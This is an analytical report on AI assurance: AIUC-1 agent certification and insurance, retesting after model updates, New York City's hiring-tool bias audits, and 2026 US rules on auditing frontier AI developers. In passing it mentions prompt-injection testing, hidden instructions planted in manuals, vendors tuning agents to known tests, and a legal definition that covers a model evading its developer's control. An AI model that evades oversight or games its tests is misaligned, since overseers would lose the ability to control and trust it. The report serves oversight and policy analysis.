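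Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Because half the controls are optional, two certified vendors may have done quite different amounts of work. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) notes that this version added controls for voice agents and that AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask which version a certificate refers to.

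The evidence comes from both documents and tests. The best independent account is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. It describes how an outside auditor collects evidence about the vendor's controls and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* matches this account, offering audits of a vendor's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Other auditors include Schellman, the first that AIUC authorised, and Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation.

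That accreditation comes from AIUC, not from a national accreditor such as UKAS, which many ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers have. However, AIUC-1 requires adversarial testing of the product, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not. This comparison is correct, although Sensiba makes it to sell its audits.

Zeltser points out two weaknesses that matter for industrial use. First, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The maintenance vendor could submit the version that answers questions and leave out the tool that takes pumps out of service. Second, some controls in the safety and society areas depend on judgement, and a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. Safety is the area a plant manager cares about most, so the manufacturer should ask which safety controls AIUC tested.

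### Certified products and one published result

KPMG lists Fin (customer service), Harvey (legal work), and Cursor and Lovable (writing software) as certified companies or products. Moras's *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* confirms Cursor's certificate. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its own certificate in May. An unofficial wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, adds UiPath, which automates office processes, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. All of these products work on computers and telephones, so their certificates give little indication of how AIUC-1 would apply to an agent that can stop a pump.

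Since June 2026, certified vendors can also display an AIUC-1 mark in the public vendor registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit. Buyers can therefore check more easily that a vendor is certified, but they still need the report to learn what the auditor looked at.

KPMG has published the most informative test result. According to CFO Dive, it put one of its own agents, aIQ Capture, through more than 900 tests, including ones for hallucinations, unsafe content and prompt injection, and the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. By the 3/*n* rule, the agent's serious failure rate could still be as high as one in 300, if the tests are independent and typical of what the agent will face.

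The tests support a weaker claim about any one kind of attack. If 225 of them were prompt injections, the success rate for those could be as high as 1.3%. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A finding of "no critical or major vulnerabilities" also allows for minor ones, and people can disagree about which vulnerabilities are minor.

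The number of tests seems to vary a lot between products. Fieldguide says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, and the wiki quotes UiPath as reporting more than 2,000. Running more tests helps only if they differ from one another, since 1,000 rewordings of one attack mostly show how the product handles that attack.

Nearly all the praise for AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell audits, sell help with preparing for them, or hold certificates. Some of them also help to shape the standard. KPMG is joining the consortium that advises on it, and ElevenLabs contributes to its technical content. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium, lists Salesforce, Oracle, Databricks and the bank JP Morgan among the other members. These ties don't make the tests bad, since vendors know how agents fail and a standard written without them might be worse. But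 Zeltser analyses how the scheme works without testing any certified agents. An outsider could provide a stronger check by attacking several certified agents and several uncertified ones and publishing both sets of results.

### The accountants join in

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026). Desai runs Schellman and therefore has an interest in the offering's success. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, reports that the offering is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027,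 so a vendor that advertises it today is at best taking part in the pilot.

The combination makes sense because a buyer would learn from one engagement whether the vendor protects its data and whether the agent resists attack. The AICPA also brings a long-established system of professional rules and peer review, in which accountants inspect each other's work. AIUC lacks such a system.

SOC 2 has its own credibility problems, however. A Journal of Accountancy podcast describes technology vendors entering the market with promises of "fast and easy" reports. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* warns of firms that have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. A software company and a hospital supplier don't have identical risks, so a firm that gives both the same risk assessment hasn't properly examined at least one of them.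 The AICPA has rightly told its peer reviewers to watch for this, but peer review of accountants may not cover the adversarial tests, because AIUC runs those itself.

### Why an insurer might want honest tests

AIUC claims that insurance will keep testers honest. An insurer sets a premium by multiplying the chance of a claim by its likely size, then adding costs and profit. Suppose a typical claim for the maintenance agent's wrong orders is $500,000. If the chance of a claim is 4% a year, the expected cost is $20,000 a year. If good test results persuade the insurer that the chance is 2%, the expected cost falls to $10,000, and the premium can fall too. The insurer can also refuse to cover an untested agent.

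*How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms' E&O Insurance* (Soupel, 2026) reports that some insurers increasingly consider how a business uses AI when they set premiums and terms. According to AgentCertified, an unsigned website, AIUC requires an audit and more than 5,000 simulated attacks before it issues cover, and ties the price to the results. That would be a strong link between testing and price, but an anonymous page is weak evidence, and a vendor's actual quote would be much better.

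The argument is that an insurer has more reason to test honestly than an ordinary auditor, because it has to pay for the damage if it passes a dangerous agent. An ordinary auditor is paid by the vendor and loses little by being generous, unless a client or regulator finds out. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with an AIUC co-founder and a Schellman manager, describes the tester as having "skin in the game", with cover arranged through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers take on unusual risks.

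Critics see the same arrangement as a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares it with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave overly generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that rating agencies didn't have to cover the losses, whereas AIUC would lose money on certified agents that cause losses.

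The founders' argument is reasonable, but it applies only to agents that AIUC insures and only to the share of each loss that AIUC bears. If a vendor buys a certificate but no insurance policy, AIUC risks only its reputation. If other insurers at Lloyd's carry most of the risk, AIUC has a weaker incentive, although those insurers then have a reason to check its tests.

Even a fully exposed insurer will learn slowly when losses are rare. If it covers 200 agents, and careful testing keeps each one's chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year, it has a 55% chance of getting through three years without a disaster. If lax testing doubled the risk, it would still have a 30% chance. The insurer could therefore learn very little from three years without a disaster about whether its tests work, and in the meantime the lax tests would be cheaper and more popular with vendors.

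These calculations assume that disasters are independent. But many agents run on the same few language models, so one newly discovered attack could produce claims on dozens of policies in the same week. Car insurers can estimate the risk of simultaneous claims from decades of accident data, but AIUC opened for business in 2025 and has almost no claims history.

The largest losses could also far exceed the insurance cover. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, repeats AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. If the policy pays at most $5 million, the insurer bears 2.5% of that loss and others bear the rest. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to distinguish a $5 million accident from a $200 million one.

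An insurer can also protect itself by excluding a risk, which is cheaper than testing for it. According to AI CERTs, several major insurers have recently added broad exclusions for algorithmic decisions or deepfakes. Counterpart, a Los Angeles company, has instead added harms from AI agents to its professional liability cover, for both the policyholder's own losses and claims by others. An insurer's financial reason to test therefore depends on what the policy covers. If the maintenance vendor's policy excludes bodily injury, the insurer loses nothing when a technician gets hurt, so it has no financial reason to test for that risk.

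Insurance should therefore do most to improve tests for frequent, moderately expensive failures, such as wrong orders or bad refunds, where claims arrive quickly. It helps much less with deaths and plant explosions, the main concerns of industrial safety. Neely suggests asking who underwrites an agent and what they excluded. The manufacturer should also ask for the coverage limit and proof that the vendor bought a policy.

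### Retesting after a change

AIUC retests a certified agent at least once a quarter. Cabahu says this is to keep up with changes in AI risks and in defences against them. Those changes do call for regular tests, because a new attack can make even an unchanged agent vulnerable. But the agent changes too, and its model supplier may update the model between tests.

Suppose AIUC tests the maintenance agent on 10 January 2027 and issues a certificate. On 3 February the supplier replaces the language model. The next quarterly test is on 10 April, so for 66 days the vendor holds a valid certificate for an agent whose current model AIUC has never tested. If the agent takes 200 actions a day and the new model raises the rate of wrong actions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, technicians will deal with about 66 wrong actions in that time instead of 13.

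During those 66 days, the certificate is still evidence about the vendor's procedures, such as who approves a release and who reads the logs, but only weak evidence about the agent's behaviour. The procedures probably haven't changed. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

"At least quarterly" allows extra tests, and a buyer who wants one after each important change should require it in the contract. Sensible triggers might include the following.

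| Change | What it can affect | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the language model | Any answer or action | Everything |
| The vendor rewrites the agent's instructions or filters | Refusals and resistance to attack | All attacks, and a sample of ordinary tasks |
| The vendor adds a tool or widens the agent's permissions | Actions that used to be impossible | New tests and attacks for that tool, and the old attacks again |
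| The manufacturer loads new manuals | Answers about those machines | Questions on the new manuals, and a check for hidden instructions |
| Someone reports an accident or a new attack | Weaknesses that were there all along | The same failure, on every version in use |

A full test after every small model update may be reasonable, because automated tests are fairly easy to repeat once written, and experts can concentrate on marking the answers that changed.

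The retest also has to be sensitive enough to detect a difference between the old and new models. Suppose the old model fails 9 of 900 test cases and the new one fails 18 of 900 fresh ones. The failure rate seems to have doubled, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the models were equally good. Running the same 900 cases on both models gives a clearer answer. If the new model fails 12 cases that the old one passed, and passes 3 that the old one failed, the totals could still be 9 and 18, but a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The tester should also add some fresh cases, in case the vendor has tuned the agent to the old ones.

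None of this works if the vendor doesn't know that the model has changed. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed model version, while others update the model without changing its name. To detect such updates, the vendor can run the same 50 tasks every morning and investigate if the results shift. This will catch large changes quickly but probably miss small ones.

Besides fixing the model version, the manufacturer's contract could require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of a new version and provide both versions' results on the same tests. The manufacturer can use the 30 days to run its own 500 maintenance questions, which AIUC's tests don't replace. Until the new version passes, the agent should only answer questions. The manufacturer should also find out how long the supplier will keep the old version running, in case the vendor needs to go back to it.

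## New York City's hiring-tool audits: what a legal mandate achieved

AIUC-1 certification is voluntary for vendors, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since 5 July 2023 to get an outside bias audit of certain software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

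The law covers many kinds of hiring software and is not specific to generative AI, though it could apply to a language model that ranks CVs. Its results are still relevant to audit mandates in general because its main problems could arise with any software: who decides which systems are covered, what auditors get to see and who checks their work. The law also has more than three years of history, while the newer state laws on audits of frontier AI developers have almost none.

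### What employers have to do

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it will use the tool. The employer must state in the notice that candidates can ask for a different process, but it doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

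Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by system, job advertisement or applicant.

The law covers a hiring tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached some other way. If a company gives a CV-scoring tool a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each, the law applies, but it doesn't apply to a company that uses the same software and weights all three equally. The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*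 that the draft rules defined these tools too narrowly.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

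US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though doing so could still breach other laws against discrimination.

The ratio is also imprecise when groups are small. With 100 men and 100 women, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the result is consistent with either serious bias against women or a slight preference for them. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some very imprecise figures, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

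When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide bias near the top. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 40 candidates, and 30 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

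A good ratio doesn't show that the tool picks the right people either. With enough applicants, a lottery would score close to 1. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that US civil rights law sets a more useful test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. If the manufacturer used its assistant's logs to score technicians in New York for promotion, it might need a bias audit, but the audit wouldn't show whether high scorers could repair a pump.

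### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

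These low numbers don't mean that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students didn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders who find nothing can't tell whether an employer broke the law or was never subject to it. The sample also leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect.

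A longer search found more audits, but still not many. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months and collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year the employer uses the tool.

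### What the auditors had to work with

Most employers lease their hiring software, and the city can regulate the employers but not vendors based elsewhere. The employer therefore has to pay for an audit of a system that neither it nor its auditor can usually inspect. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's vague wording would let bad actors choose convenient data or comply in name only. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

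An employer may rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, so its audit may contain little or nothing about its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of published audit reports used test data, and that some auditors had filled in candidates' scores with a random number generator, so those audits didn't measure how the hiring tool scores people.

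Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a result. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* more applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*). In the example with 40 women selected out of 100, 50 more applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere from 27% to 60%. If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2.

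These limits assume that everyone of unknown background belongs to one group, which is unlikely. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that some vendors present as proof of fairness.

### One problem or seventeen

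The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public information line, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits.

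The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had published the results. Nobody had fully investigated these cases. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the check covered only companies that had at least tried to comply.

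The city's defence is partly reasonable. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said the department had received few complaints and preferred an "education-first approach". The complaint count is weak evidence of compliance because most test calls were misrouted. The lack of expertise is a better excuse, but the city's technology office could have helped, and the Comptroller found that the department had hardly used it.

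The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, arguing that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

### Why so few employers published

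Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which is probably the main reason so few published audits. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed employers in Wright and colleagues' sample, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right, but an outsider can't check, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

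Providers that claim an exemption from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules must at least register the system, so regulators know which systems to check. Wright and colleagues would go further and extend New York's law to any tool that reduces a candidate's data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use the tool. Either change would make it much easier to tell whether an employer without an audit was required to have one.

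Because enforcement depended on complaints, employers could use this freedom at almost no risk. To complain, a candidate has to know that the employer used a tool, that the law covers the tool, and that the audit is missing rather than hard to find. The students, who had training, clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in a typical search. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. Either way, the department could read employers' public websites without special powers, and its check of the 32 companies suggests that more complaints alone wouldn't have fixed enforcement.

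The evidence that fear of lawsuits kept employers from publishing audits is more mixed. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they collected were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers were hiding bad results.

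But Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits in their larger collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers and vendors did publish unflattering figures. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations). If 2.3% of all ratios are low and they are spread randomly, about 42% of such audits will contain at least one low ratio. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below 0.8. The 53% figure is roughly what we would expect if that is true and employers published good and bad results alike.

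The size of the fines doesn't fully support the lawsuit explanation either. A single violation lasting a whole year could bring $547,500 in fines, more than the $365,000 a company paid in the first US settlement over automated hiring bias, which concerned software that rejected older applicants. Publishing looks riskier mainly because employers don't expect to be fined. If an employer puts the chance of a fine at 1% a year, the expected cost of even that maximum is only about $5,500 a year.

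Federal policy may since have reduced employers' fear of lawsuits. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rules on disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that unfairly screens out one group. If fear of federal action was the main obstacle, more employers should now be willing to publish. The counts by Wright and colleagues and by Gerchick and colleagues both end before this change, so they can't show whether that has happened.

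The mandate made 116 audits public, gave at least 11 audit firms work, and led some employers to reconsider their software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same, even without enforcement. Whether dropping the tools made hiring fairer is unknown, because the candidates now face human reviewers, whose impact ratios nobody has to publish.

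### A tougher department in 2026

The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the department. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

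This could address the shortage of staff and technical skill that Mayuga described, but it doesn't change the definition that lets employers decide whether they are covered. A fine for an employer that had published nothing would be the most informative case, because the department would first have to establish how that employer's managers use the score.

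## Auditing frontier AI developers: new American rules and what auditors can verify

New York City made employers pay for audits of software that neither they nor their auditors could usually inspect. The manufacturer has a similar problem with its maintenance assistant. It can test what the assistant writes, but it can't see how the supplier trained the language model, who can access the model's files, or what problems the supplier's staff have found, so it relies on others to check these things at the supplier.

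Those checks have mostly been up to the supplier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI. Most outside assessments of AI use only public information and products. A developer that grants more access usually does so under a private contract, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

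In 2026 three American states passed laws on outside audits of AI, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. The rules mainly concern frontier models, the most capable ones on the market or in development.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

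The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²³, less than 1% of the threshold. If the manufacturer's integrator chose a small open model like this, the law's audit might never cover it.

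Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a covered developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the risks from models it uses only internally, and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). An auditor checks each year whether the developer has met these requirements.

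The auditor doesn't need a licence. It must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking.

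The auditor's report states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

It is less clear whether those officials can see the rest. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The developer must at least describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

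A bad audit finding carries no penalty of its own. The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to report a serious incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The audit provisions don't let the state withdraw a model because its developer did badly in an audit.

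Since the developer writes the framework, its lawyers have a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises an outside test before every release but skips it for one release in four. Another promises outside tests only when it considers them useful, and tests one release in four. The first company could be fined for breaking its framework, while the second has complied despite testing far less. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

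The law also focuses on catastrophic risks, which must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A wrong torque value that injures one technician falls far short of this definition. Even one that wrecked a chemical plant would probably fall outside it, because a person would have acted on the model's bad advice.

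The manufacturer can still use some of what the law makes public. The developer must explain in its framework when it considers a model substantially modified, and must publish a new report with the release date, intended uses and restrictions whenever it deploys such a version. The manufacturer can use each new report as a signal to retest the assistant, though this won't catch smaller updates.

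### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

California, by contrast, will regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove an organisation for problems such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. It will consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and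 AI safety experts.

A bad finding has no automatic consequence for the developer. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the law's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it.

An early draft would have given developers much more legal protection. Under the version officially summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care. A person injured by the model would have had to overcome that presumption, even if the certifier had examined quite different dangers. Legislators were right to drop it, because it was the kind of protection for AI companies that the Center for Democracy and Technology warned about.

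The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must show their number in advertisements and sign and date a statement in each report. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some rules, and their own board investigates complaints about them.

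A registration number is weaker evidence of an auditor's quality than a designation, because designation is supposed to involve a judgement about expertise, while registration mainly gives buyers the auditor's identity and a place to complain. Illinois' audits will start a year before California must have its registry in place, so the first audit reports may well come from firms that no state has vetted.

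Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, expects a licensing bill in early 2027. For now, Virginia has no rules on who may audit, what auditors must examine or what happens after a bad result.

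The UK Government's 2025 roadmap also addresses the competence of auditors before the audits themselves, but relies on voluntary measures. The government plans a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, which could later support professional certification, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This order has merit, since New York City required audits before anyone had settled what made an auditor competent. However, no developer has to accept an audit, so even a well-trained auditor can see only what the developer agrees to show.

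### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page *Accord on Super Intelligence*. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at each company:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether models break into computer systems;
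- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

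*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet.

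This means the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards are ready and may at first have nothing to audit against. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would later be checking its own advice. The companies have also set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no report in 2027 and still have kept its promise.

The accord also sets no qualifications for the auditor. An accounting firm, a security company and a research group could all fit the description, but they would do very different work. Desai reasonably asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm would benefit from stricter rules on who may do such work.

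The accord does have two advantages over the Illinois law. It starts a year earlier, and its auditors are meant to assess whether controls work, which is harder than checking whether a company followed its own document.

| Rule | Who may audit | What they examine | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework | A redacted report, and possibly a fine if the developer broke the law or its framework |
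| California SB 813 | Organisations may apply for state designation | AI risks and controls, if a developer asks for an audit | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing automatic for the developer |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |
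| UK roadmap | Anyone a client hires | Whatever the contract covers | Whatever the contract provides |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the developer chooses its auditor. Illinois and California let the developer pay the auditor but forbid any fee that depends on the result. The fee ban doesn't stop a developer from switching to a more lenient auditor the next year.

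Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, the auditor's expected loss from writing it is 40% of $8 million, or $3.2 million, even though the contract contains no improper term. An auditor that loses a client also can't easily find another, because only six companies signed the accord and probably few others will meet Illinois' thresholds.

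Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The Illinois law has no waiting period and doesn't say whether other paid work for the developer counts as a financial interest. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit.

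An evaluation clearinghouse would go further by collecting developers' fees in a common fund and assigning each developer an auditor. An auditor could then write a harsh report without risking the loss of a client. But if developers controlled the clearinghouse's board, auditors would again depend for work on the companies they audit. There may also not be enough competent auditors yet. A sensible first step might be to let developers keep paying their auditors directly while an outside body picks the auditor from a short list.

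Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. California's agency could become a modest version of this, since it will be able to investigate registered auditors, but Illinois has nothing similar.

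Some of the paper's authors have a stake in its proposals because they work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR and AIUC, which would gain work or influence from more auditing. The proposals would nonetheless restrict auditors as well as developers.

### The complaint about fifty rulebooks

Industry mainly objects that the state laws are fragmented. A developer that sells one model nationwide could end up describing the same tests to several regulators in several formats. Skadden advises developers to work out how a compliance programme for Illinois can fit with any they already have for California and New York. Newsom has also called on the federal government to pass national rules.

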